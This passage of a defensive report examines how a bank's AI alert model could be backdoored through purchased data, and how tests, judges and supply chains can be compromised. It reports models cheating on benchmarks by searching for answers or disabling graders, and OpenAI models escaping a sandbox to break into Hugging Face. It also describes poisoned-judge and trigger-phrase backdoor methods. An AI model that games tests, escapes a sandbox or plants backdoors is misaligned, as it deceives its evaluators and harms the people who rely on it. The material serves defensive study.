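Models that can search the web or open files sometimes find the answers during a test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, calls this "solution contamination". The center found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking exercises and newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. NIST also cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging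 Face* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the models that The Decoder lists had cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, although nobody had prompted them to cheat. The institute counted online searches, guessed solutions and attacks on the test's infrastructure as cheating.

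A model can gain an advantage from a search even if the search doesn't return the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the mildest level, a search returns links that name the benchmark. At the next level, the model finds pages with context about the question, which narrows down the possible answers. At the worst level, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the model only has to copy the answer.

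The invented bank's alert model has no web access and outputs one word, so it cannot look anything up. The risk would arise if the bank replaced the model with an agent that could open files and the answer key was in a folder the agent could read.

### Training on the test

A model may also have learned the answers before the test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write code. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that models had trained on the solutions. The problems come from public code repositories that many model developers also use as training data.

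To measure this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem statement never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

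The bank could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the vendor's annotators wrote both the 40,000 fine-tuning examples and the 4,000 test cases from the same templates, some test cases would differ from training examples only in names and amounts. The model would do well on them without having learned much about laundering. This overlap would make the 95% less informative and could hide an ordinary weakness, though it would not plant a backdoor. The bank should report the score on the vendor's 4,000 cases separately from the score on its own 6,000. A much higher score on the vendor's cases would be a reason to look for near copies, though those cases might simply be easier.

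### Altered answer keys

Anyone who can edit the answer key can make a bad model look good. The closest measured evidence comes from answer keys that contained accidental errors. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that its automatic checks rejected correct solutions. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the checks required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem statement did not give. In 18.8%, they tested for features that the statement did not specify.

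At least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) had these flaws, even though three experts had independently checked every problem in an earlier review. Reviewers who missed that many accidental errors could also miss a few deliberate ones.

A malicious change might be even harder to find. OpenAI's audit started from problems the model had failed, which is a sensible way to find correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. But the backdoored model's answers would match the key on the vendor's 25 altered "spring orchard renewal" cases, so investigators who reviewed only the model's failures would miss them.

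The bank could find them by training a second model on only its own 60,000 alerts and running both models through the test. The second model wasn't trained on the phrase, so it should answer "escalate" in most of the 25 cases. If both models are 95% accurate, they can disagree on at most 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, which an investigator could read in 50 hours. This comparison also works when the answer key is correct, as long as some test cases contain the phrase.

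### Compromised judges

A program can check one-word answers against a key. If the bank also wanted the model to write a reason for each decision, there would be no single correct answer to check against, so the bank might use a second language model to judge the reasons.

Tong and colleagues showed that a judge can have a backdoor. They fine-tuned a judge that gives marks from 1 to 5, and trained another model to include the meaningless token "cf" in every answer. When they poisoned 1% of the judge's training data, the average mark for those answers rose from about 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave the top mark 81% of the time. The answers were still poor. In the main experiment, which poisoned 10% of the data, an unpoisoned model gave them about 1.6.

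The 1% result assumes the attacker can choose which of the judge's training examples to change. A malicious annotator, who writes and labels some examples but cannot choose which ones the developer uses, had mixed success with 10% poisoning. The average mark rose from 1.35 to 2.96 when the trigger was "cf", and from 2.38 to 4.62 when it was a writing style. The researchers also hid the trigger in the rubric, the scoring rules that the judge reads with each answer, which raised the average from 1.48 to 4.44. A bank that checks only the answers going to a judge would miss a trigger in the rubric.

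A routine check of the judge might not reveal the problem either. Before the poisoning, the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 42.5% of clean answers. Afterwards, agreement ranged from 24% to 55% for judges that favoured the attacker's model. A change is hard to interpret when agreement is already so low and variable.

This attack requires influence over both the judge and the model it marks. A vendor that supplied data for both would have that influence, as would the publisher of a base model that the bank used for both. Tong and colleagues found a simple remedy: averaging the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model for different kinds of marking. In the worst case they tested, this reduced the share of top marks from 94% to zero, even though both judges were poisoned. An attacker who expected the bank to merge its judges might do better. The bank should also have people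 re-mark a random sample of answers, because their marks do not depend on the judge's training.

A judge or scoring program that hasn't been tampered with can also be fooled. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey from March 2026, lists attacks on judges, including one that uses fake reasoning. NIST's center reports that some models got better scores on coding tests by disabling the checks in the code, which it calls "grader gaming".

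### Protecting the test

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies kinds of contamination by the safeguard each one defeats. A bank can classify the four failures above in much the same way, since none of the usual defences covers them all.

| Defence | Leaked answers | Training on the test | Altered answer key | Compromised judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Yes | Yes | No | No |
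| Separate custody | Yes | Yes, if the model's builders cannot read the test | Yes, unless the culprit is a custodian | Only against a swapped judge |
| Hashes fixed before training | No | Exact copies only | Changes made after hashing | Changes made after hashing |
| Canary strings | No | Accidental cases only | No | No |
| Fresh cases | Mostly | Yes | Only for the old key | No |
| Authors independent of the vendor | Leaks from the vendor | Yes, for the vendor's data | Yes, if the vendor altered it | Only if people also do the marking |

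A private test set is one that the bank never publishes or shows to the vendor. OpenAI now favours this approach, though it acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources. It cites GDPval, for which experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. The bank already has 6,000 private cases from its own files. These are less private if the bank tests a hosted model, because every question then goes to the developer's machines and only the contract prevents the developer from keeping it.

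Under separate custody, the people who build the model cannot read or edit the test, and the people who keep the test cannot edit the training data. An insider would then need an accomplice to both plant the 250 examples and change the answer key to match. Banks already divide duties this way for payments, so staff need little explanation of the idea.

Before fine-tuning starts, the custodians can also hash the test cases, the answer key, the scoring rules and the judge's files, and give the hash to internal audit. If anyone later adjusted the key to suit the finished model, the files would no longer match that hash. A hash computed after the test would show only that nobody had changed the files since then. Hashing each test case separately also lets a program search the training data for exact copies, though it would miss a copy with even one word changed.

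A canary string is a long random string that test writers put in every file of a test. Developers can program their software to discard any document that contains it, and if a model can complete the string from its first half, it must have trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings, and password protection for tests posted online. The bank could put a canary in its own test files and have the pipeline stop if the string turns up in the training data. This takes almost no effort and guards well against carelessness, but a person who wants to train on the test can delete the string.

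Fresh cases are ones that did not exist when the model was trained. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on the test questions. The models' scores on those questions rose notably, but they improved much less on newly generated questions. Last month's alerts would serve as fresh cases for the bank once investigators had labelled them.

The most valuable defence against the invented bank's vendor is probably to have people unconnected to the vendor write or relabel the test. Relabelling all 4,000 of the vendor's cases without seeing its answers would take 200 hours and should expose most of the 25 altered ones.

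### A test that must contain the trigger

Even if the bank used all these defences, it would have an honest test with only about a 1% chance of containing the phrase. To do better, it has to design a test around triggers. The fine-tuning data is a good place to start, because if the model learned the phrase from that data, the phrase must be in it.

Testers could therefore collect every payment reference in the 100,000 fine-tuning examples and insert each one into 20 alerts that plainly deserve escalation. This would take at most 2 million runs, and the computing needed is modest because the model outputs only one word per run. If a reference changed the model's answer to "close" on most of the 20 alerts, the testers would send it to an investigator. This resembles the crude ranking method in the *ToxScreen* experiments, except that here the real trigger is certain to be on the list because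 it appears in the training data.

The same test can cover customer names, countries or any other field that should not decide the outcome. It would miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, or one already in the base model, and it would falsely flag some words, such as "payroll". Still, it would give a bank some evidence about phrase triggers in purchased data, which an accuracy score cannot provide.

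### How monitoring limits the harm

Defenders of existing supervision can concede most of this and still argue that the bank is reasonably safe. Testers have to guess the trigger before launch, but the launderer has to use it afterward, and each use leaves an alert containing the trigger in the bank's own records. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation, which is why it also expects monitoring.

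If investigators re-read a random 2% of the alerts that the model closes, the launderer will get 50 alerts closed on average before one is re-read. If they re-read 10%, the average is ten. For a model that closes 100,000 alerts a year, re-reading 2% takes 100 hours and re-reading 10% takes 500. The bank can also limit which alerts the model may close without a person. If the limit is, for example, alerts involving less than $20,000, the launderer can hide less than $1 million in 50 closed alerts and less than $200,000 in ten. These limits apply whatever the trigger is and however it got into the model, provided the investigator who re-reads the alert recognizes the mistake and follows it up.

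The re-reading is essential because a bank rarely finds out whether its money laundering model was right. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, and can compare that with its credit model's prediction. When a money laundering model closes an alert, usually nothing further happens, whether the customer was innocent or not, so a bank that relied on real outcomes to monitor the model would mostly have to wait for the police to contact it.

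Hospitals are adopting a similar approach, according to Artsi and colleagues, who consider one-time validation inadequate. Each new version of a model first runs alongside the old one, and staff log its outputs but don't act on them. The hospital then introduces it gradually and automatically switches back to the old version if performance drops. The bank could run its alert model this way for three months while investigators still decided every case. This would give it a fair picture of the model's ordinary mistakes. But a patient launderer could wait until the trial was over, so the re-reading has to continue as long as the model is in use.

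Monitoring suits the alert model because each wrongly closed alert does limited damage and the launderer needs many of them. It is much weaker protection against an AI agent like the ones Boisvert and colleagues poisoned, because such an agent could send a customer's confidential data to an outside server the first time the trigger appeared.

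## What has happened to data suppliers and hosting platforms

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far in their own experiments. A bank deciding what to spend on defences also needs to know whether criminals plant them. Its existing controls may be enough if almost nobody does, but if attackers often succeed unnoticed, it could be worth spending a lot to sign every dataset and scan every model.

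News reports use the word "breach" for events that have very different consequences for a model, so it helps to grade them:

- Exposure means that an outsider could have read data or credentials (passwords and access keys).
- Theft means that an outsider took them.
- Tampering means that someone altered a dataset or model, or published a malicious one.
- A working backdoor means that a model in real use had hidden behaviour that someone had planted.

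Copying the invented bank's 40,000 purchased alerts does not change its model. But stolen credentials often let a thief write files as well as read them, so theft can lead to tampering.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts to produce training and evaluation data for AI developers, much as the alert vendor does for the bank. In late March 2026, an attacker published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that companies use to connect their programs to language models. Mercor (2026) says the attacker designed these versions to steal credentials from any system that installed them. VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* reports that two altered versions were briefly available. Mercor told reporters it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

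It is less clear what the attacker took. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on April 2 that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes, but VPNCentral says nobody has fully verified that figure in public. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an OECD incident database, lists AI training information among the exposed material.

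Mercor announced on June 25 that its investigation was complete. It said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. It said the impact on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

Mercor did not say whether anyone had altered a dataset. That does not mean someone did, since the malicious code was for stealing credentials, and a group that wants to sell data or demand a ransom gains little by changing labels. But a customer about to train a model on Mercor's data would want to know. Some customers may already know, because Mercor says it gave each of them the findings relevant to it. A customer with signed hashes from before the breach could also check that older files were unchanged. The hashes would not help with files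 that Mercor first signed while the intruder had access.

It is also unclear how customers reacted. According to the OECD summary, Meta halted its work with Mercor. In June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs", meaning the developers of the most advanced models, had increased their work with it over the previous few months. It did not name them, so Meta may or may not have returned. If Mercor's account is right, it lost little business over the breach, which is discouraging for anyone who expects customers to punish careless data suppliers. A bank whose supplier has been breached could use the notice clause in its contract to ask which files the intruder could have written to, and whether the supplier has compared them with earlier copies.

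### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that anyone can download, and a bank that starts from an open-weight model may well get it there. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the platform's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

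Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. On July 27, it published a more detailed technical timeline. Schneier quotes a corrected version of the timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest they are connected to the challenges and solutions of two hacking benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym.

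The intruder therefore targeted evaluation data, apparently to copy answers. Doing so didn't require altering any training data. The absence of altered datasets is reassuring for Hugging Face's users, but it is weak evidence of what a money launderer or a hostile government would do with the same access.

The intruder had access to much more than five datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists an internal database, service credentials and a small set of code repositories, and notes that the intruder also obtained write permission. Someone with that permission might have changed the software that handles other people's files.

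Hugging Face had several reasons to conclude that this had not happened. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's reviewers found no unauthorized changes in the code repositories. Its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of programs) also matched their expected hashes. The intruder had read the internal database but not written to it, and network logs ruled out bulk copying.

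Supporters of signing can fairly call this a success, because the company had expected values to compare with and could therefore give a reason for trusting its software after an intruder gained write access. The comparison is convincing only if the intruder could not also change the expected values. It covered the company's own software, so a clean result does not show that every public dataset is unchanged. Dubach calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings" because they depend on the logs and machines that investigators examined. Outside specialists assisted Hugging Face, but noze notes that there was still no independent forensic confirmation.

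A bank that had recorded its base model's hash before July 9 could tell whether the model had since changed by comparing that hash with the hash of a fresh download. Without an earlier hash, it would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### What banks were told to learn

The intrusion did not directly affect the financial industry, but *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) presents it as a warning to banks deploying AI agents.

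PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI’s Own Hack* draws a different lesson from the clean-up, arguing that banks need models they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack code to commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. The article gives Capital One as an example of a bank that starts from open models and customizes them heavily, though it still uses closed models where raw capability matters most.

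For tampered data, this advice has both a benefit and a drawback. A bank with its own copy of a model can run scanners and probes that it couldn't run on a hosted model. But it also has to get the weights from somewhere, often a public platform, and check that they are the ones the developer published.

The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit weaknesses in the software Hugging Face runs to process uploaded datasets, making it reveal local files and run commands. This is the most useful lesson for the invented bank, because its conversion program could be exploited the same way when it opens the vendor's file. An attacker who took control of that program might also edit the 60,000 in-house alerts, and staff would not discover the attack by relabelling a sample of the vendor's file.

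In its advisory *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, tells organizations to treat the pipelines that process datasets and models as primary attack surfaces, and to disable or tightly control any feature that lets a dataset run code. It also recommends doing this processing in short-lived, isolated environments, with as few credentials on each machine as possible. The bank could follow this advice by converting the vendor's file on a machine that has no access to its other data.

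### Malicious files on public platforms

Other incidents on public platforms have mostly involved credentials or ordinary malware. In 2024, Hugging Face found unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications, and suspected that outsiders had reached some of the authentication secrets stored there. It revoked the affected access tokens, according to *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024).

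Credentials also turn up inside training data. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scanned 7.6 petabytes of AI training data and found credentials that still worked and allowed changes to their owners' accounts. One owner was a developer at a bank. Anyone who downloaded the data could have found the same credentials.

In a case that infosecge (2026) describes, an attacker set up a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copying the model's description almost word for word. It included a program that looked like a normal model loader but stole credentials. This is a confirmed malicious upload, but the harm came from the program, not from anything a model had learned. A bank could defend against such an attack by checking the publisher's identity and refusing to run code that arrives with a model, but not by scanning the weights for backdoors.

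The account most similar to the spring orchard attack is also the least reliable. The Gupta Log (2026), a personal blog, describes a Hugging Face dataset with 2,400 downloads and rows that could plant a backdoor in a model trained on them. Nobody else has confirmed the story. When the writer reported the dataset in April 2026, the platform removed it within 48 hours but said it had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it. The writer does not know whether anyone trained a model on the data.

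PYMNTS's *Anthropic* attributes to Microsoft the claim that attackers are using badly configured cloud storage to alter or insert training data. The article identifies no victim, dataset or affected model, so it does not document a case, but it gives banks a reason to check their storage settings.

None of these incidents is a confirmed backdoor planted through data at a bank, insurer or hospital. A bank did report an AI data incident in 2026, but in that case customer data left the bank when an employee uploaded it to an unauthorized AI application (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*). The bank says it contacted the vendor in time to keep the data out of any model's training.

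| Incident | Highest grade established | What is unproven or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2026 | Exposure of data | The theft of 4 terabytes, and whether anyone altered a dataset |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Theft of credentials, with five customer datasets accessed | Independent confirmation that public files were unaltered |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Suspected exposure of credentials | How many secrets outsiders reached |
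| Credentials in training data | Exposure | Whether anyone misused them |
| Imitation of OpenAI's repository | Tampering, by means of malware | Any effect on a model's learned behaviour |
| Dataset described in The Gupta Log | None, because the account is unconfirmed | The poisoning, the downloads and any effect |
| Customer data uploaded by a bank employee | Exposure | Outside confirmation that no model trained on it |

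The LiteLLM attacker also tampered with software, but the table grades what happened to Mercor's data.

### Two readings of a thin record

One explanation for the lack of confirmed backdoors is that attackers have easier ways to make money. Stolen data can be sold or held for ransom within days. A poisoned dataset pays off only if a bank buys it, trains a model on it, puts the model into service and lets it make decisions that the attacker can exploit. A launderer would also have to find out which bank that was. Most of the intruders described above were after credentials or information, which fits this explanation. Two earlier searches also support it. The TrojAI researchers found no coordinated attack in public model repositories, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned the image datasets they studied.

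The other explanation is that backdoors exist but nobody finds or reports them. A backdoored model can pass its tests, and an investigator who sees one bad decision may take it for an ordinary error. Investigators can also miss evidence in good logs. At Hugging Face, according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the intruder's traffic. A bank that did find a backdoor might keep quiet to protect its reputation. The incident rules that supervisors describe in most detail concern leaks, whereas a backdoor might instead make a model wrongly close alerts.

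A rough calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that m backdoors exist at banks, and that each becomes public with probability q. The chance that the public hears of none is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If banks publicized half of all backdoors, the chance that 20 backdoors would all stay secret is about one in a million. But suppose a bank has a 30% chance of noticing a backdoor, a 30% chance of then recognizing it as deliberate, and a 50% chance of then making it public. Each backdoor would have a 4.5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that all 20 stay secret would be about 40%. For 100 backdoors, it would be about 1%. These probabilities are invented, but with figures like these, a lack of public cases would be good evidence against a large number of attacks and poor evidence against a small number.

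After a breach, companies mostly investigate what the intruder read, so more reports of this kind would not establish whether intruders also changed data. A data supplier could test this better by comparing its files with copies from before the breach, having experts relabel a random sample of what it delivered during the breach, and publishing the results. Banks could also share suspected cases confidentially through FS-ISAC.

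A bank can work out how likely an attack would have to be for a check to pay for itself. Suppose a backdoor in the alert model would cost the invented bank $5 million. Relabelling 500 vendor alerts takes 25 hours, costs $2,500 at $100 an hour, and has at best a 96% chance of exposing the attack. The check breaks even if the chance of such an attack is about one in 1,900. An equally effective $500,000 programme would break even only if the chance were more than one in ten, and nothing in the public record supports a figure that high for a single purchased dataset. The relabelling would also catch honest mistakes, so it would have some value even without an attack.

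## Whether the checks could work across many vendors and datasets

Relabelling 500 of the vendor's alerts costs the invented bank $2,500, which is cheap for one dataset. But a large bank may use hundreds of datasets from dozens of suppliers, and many of the datasets change every few months. The three views have different implications at that scale. If existing supervision is enough, banks can decide how much checking to do by rating each model's risk, as they do now. Supporters of signing point out that a program can check a hash in seconds, whether the bank has one file or ten thousand. Scanners can also run automatically, but a person has to investigate every alarm.

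### Six practices against five routes

In the table below, "prevent" means a practice can keep tampered material out of the model. "Reveal" means it can show that something is wrong, but may miss the problem. "Trace" means it only helps the bank find the source or the affected models after someone suspects a problem.

| Practice | Malicious author | Compromised vendor | Altered in storage or transit | Insider at the bank | Backdoored base model |
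|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations | Prevent, if the contract requires a second, honest annotator | Prevent some intrusions, through audited access controls | Prevent some changes on the vendor's own systems | No help, because they cover only the vendor | Trace: they identify the publisher |
| Lineage | Trace: finds every model that used the batch | Trace: finds models that used files from the breach period | Reveal, if the records include hashes | Reveal, unless the insider edits a file by hand | Trace: finds every model built on it |
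| Signatures | Trace: identify the annotator's key | Reveal changes to files signed before the breach | Prevent: a failed check stops the training run | Prevent, unless the insider can sign alone | Prevent a swapped download, but only trace a dishonest publisher |
| Data inspection | Reveal: blind relabelling finds wrong labels | Reveal, for both training and test examples | Reveal, if staff inspect the downloaded file | Reveal, if staff inspect the final mix | No help, because the bank rarely has the data |
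| Model inspection | Reveal, mainly for fixed phrases | Reveal, mainly for fixed phrases | Reveal, mainly for fixed phrases | Reveal, if the scan follows the last change | Reveal, unless the publisher is very skilled |
| Testing | Reveal, if a test case contains the trigger | Reveal, if the vendor did not write the answers | Reveal, if a test case contains the trigger | Reveal, if the insider cannot edit the test | Reveal, if the testers guess the trigger |

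No single practice covers every route. Signing works best against changes made after delivery, so it complements blind relabelling well, which works best against data that was bad on arrival. A bank with little money could start with those two, though neither would help much against a dishonest publisher of a base model.

For the "trace" entries, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends putting dataset provenance in the bill of materials, partly so that investigators can follow data through successive rounds of retraining.

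### False alarms when poisoning is rare

Suppose a large bank scans 1,000 datasets, of which one is poisoned. The scanner flags 90% of poisoned datasets and 2% of clean ones. (All these figures are assumed.) Write π for the share of datasets that are poisoned, s for the share of poisoned datasets that the scanner flags, and f for the share of clean ones that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

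πs / (πs + (1 − π)f) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998) ≈ 4%

On average, the bank would get 0.9 real alarms and 20 false ones. If staff relabelled 500 examples after each alarm, they would spend about 520 hours. After so many false alarms, they could also easily dismiss a real one. Banks already have this problem with money laundering alerts, most of which turn out to be false.

Catching every poisoned dataset would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 5%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. A bank should therefore ask a scanner's seller about false alarms first. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the seller would need to test about 150 clean cases without a false alarm, far more than the 13 clean models Microsoft's researchers tested.

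A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both checks in the table have the same assumed accuracy as the scanner above.

| When staff investigate | Poisoned datasets caught | Alarms per 1,000 datasets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check is used and raises an alarm | 90% | 21 | 4% |
| Both checks raise an alarm, with independent errors | 81% | 1.2 | 67% |
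| Both raise an alarm, and half of the first check's false alarms recur in the second | 81% | 11 | 7.5% |
| Either check raises an alarm, with independent errors | 99% | 41 | 2% |

Requiring two independent alarms reduces the work from 520 hours to about 30, but the bank then catches fewer poisoned datasets. The share of double alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common poisoning is, and there are too few recorded incidents to estimate that reliably. If one dataset in 100,000 were poisoned, only 2% of the double alarms would be real.

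### Why two checks often make the same mistake

Two checks are independent if an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Many pairs of checks are not independent. For example, one check counts the labels that go with each phrase, and another inserts payment references into suspicious alerts. Both could wrongly flag "payroll" because their results depend on the same past decisions. As the table shows, if half the false alarms recur in the second check, that check adds very little.

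Different checks can also miss the same attacks. Two scanners that search for fixed phrases will probably both miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, so running both would catch little more than running one. An attacker who knows which scanners banks use can look for triggers that those scanners miss.

A bank should therefore combine checks that rely on different evidence, such as an investigator relabeling alerts from the facts of each case and a scanner examining the model's weights or outputs. The bank can measure how often the checks make the same errors by running both on datasets it has good reason to think are clean. If each check wrongly flags 2% of these datasets and their errors are independent, both should flag the same one only about once in 2,500 datasets. Two such cases among 200 datasets would be a strong sign that the checks share a weakness.

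### How much work banks can take on

Large banks have many models to check. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that one global US bank has 2,500 to 4,999 models, while some model risk teams manage only 25 to 74. It also found that model risk teams are getting more AI work without more resources. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year, and that about 80% of banks expect more models to need validation over the next year. In Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, every bank surveyed reported more models than two years earlier, and 17% of investment banks reported an increase of more than half.

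If a bank with 2,500 models spent 25 hours relabelling examples for each, it would need 62,500 hours, or about 35 people working full time for a year. This overstates the need, because many of those models are conventional and learn from the bank's own records. But in ProSight Financial Association's *ProSight’s Model Risk Survey Highlights Core Principles, Challenges As Focus, Regulation Shift* (2026), banks of all sizes said they had too few people for model risk work. When asked what stopped them from doing more validation, 69% cited cost and 55% cited a shortage of talent.

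Many banks do not yet consistently carry out even ordinary validation of their AI systems. In a ProSight survey, 59% of institutions said they list AI systems separately from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. When asked about the systems on these lists, 42% of respondents said they never validate them, and 38% said they do so only sometimes. US agencies excluded generative AI from their model guidance in April, after the survey, so the exclusion did not cause these gaps, but it may make them harder to close.

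UK financial firms are more likely to use outside suppliers for AI systems where mistakes would matter more. The latest UK evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third-party products made up 39% of all AI systems, and that their share of systems firms rated as highly material was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had built themselves, 24% did so for third-party systems, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. The regulators caution that differences in who answered limit comparisons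 between years.

ProSight's survey results are discouraging for firms that hope to rely mainly on attestations. Almost half of respondents said that no more than a tenth of their model vendors supply evidence of independent validation. Only 2% said vendors explain the opaque parts of their models very or extremely well. Yet 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in the previous three years, which ProSight attributes to the cost of building replacements. Vendors have little reason to open their records if they know their customers will stay.

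### What the computing would cost

For fine-tuned models, computing is a much smaller problem than staff time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. The invented bank's 100,000 alerts contain about 16 million tokens, so one pass through them with a model of 8 billion weights takes

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 16,000,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning run in about half an hour. Validators could therefore repeat every such run from signed files, even at a bank with hundreds of fine-tuned models. The computing needed would be modest even in an enclave. Training a base model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly a million times as much computing, so a bank could not check a base model this way even if the developer handed over the data.

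Scanning methods differ in how much computation they need. Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as computationally intensive, unlike weight analysis. They also found that a detector built for one type of AI often fails on another, and that adapting it took their research teams significant work. A bank with alert models, document readers and customer-service agents might need a separate detector for each. A bank can spread the work of adapting a detector across 50 similar models, but not across three different ones.

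### Slow adoption of AI bills of materials

Keeping a bill of materials should be among the easiest practices to extend across a large bank, because software can generate most of the list. The two main formats have supported AI models since April 2024, but VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* reports that adoption still lags, partly because it takes engineering work as well as a policy.

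Organizations also disagree about what the list should contain. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, note that there is no widely accepted minimum. They warn that without one, organizations will build their own versions, which makes the lists more expensive to produce and harder to combine. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries have proposed 48 fields, but none is mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use as "nascent," though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally.

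Much of the information about public models is missing because their publishers have not posted it. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source OWASP tool that collects whatever a model's publisher has posted. Every bill of materials had the fields that the format requires, but documentation of matters such as datasets, limitations and safety risks was weak or absent. A bank could therefore have a valid bill of materials for its base model with almost no information about the training data. The bank should still make one, since it can fill in the fields for its own fine-tuning data and for the hash of the model it downloaded.

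### Common assessments and certified datasets

Banks could save a lot of effort by checking suppliers together. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners note that more than 4,000 US banking organizations must manage third-party risk and that they send the same vendors very similar requests. The groups propose a "common app", a standard set of information that a vendor supplies once and regulators accept as basic documentation. Each bank could then focus on what is specific to its own use. Suppose 200 banks each spend 40 hours assessing the same vendor, or 8,000 hours in all. A single 400-hour assessment would take a twentieth of that time and could include a visit to the annotators' employer that no single bank could justify.

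Small banks would probably benefit most from a common assessment, because they have the least bargaining power and the fewest specialists. But the assessment covers the vendor's controls, so, like a SOC 2 report, it would not detect 250 bad labels in a particular file. If the assessors made a mistake, all 200 banks would rely on the wrong result. Vendors could also decline to answer anything beyond the standard questions if regulators accepted the assessment, even though those questions were meant as a minimum.

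A certifier could go further and inspect the dataset, then sign its hash. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They recommend that a dedicated internal team or a certification body test models before deployment in critical systems. For datasets, certification makes most sense when many firms buy the same file. It would save no work on a batch that a vendor made for one bank. Each new version of a dataset would also need a new inspection.

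Certification also makes buyers rely heavily on one set of checks. If the certifier missed 10% of poisoned datasets, every buyer of those datasets would be exposed. If ten banks each ran a different check with only a 50% chance of detecting the poison, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in 1,000, assuming their errors were independent. Buyers should therefore keep running some of their own checks, and a certifier should keep part of its test secret so that attackers cannot prepare for it.

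### Pooled threat reports

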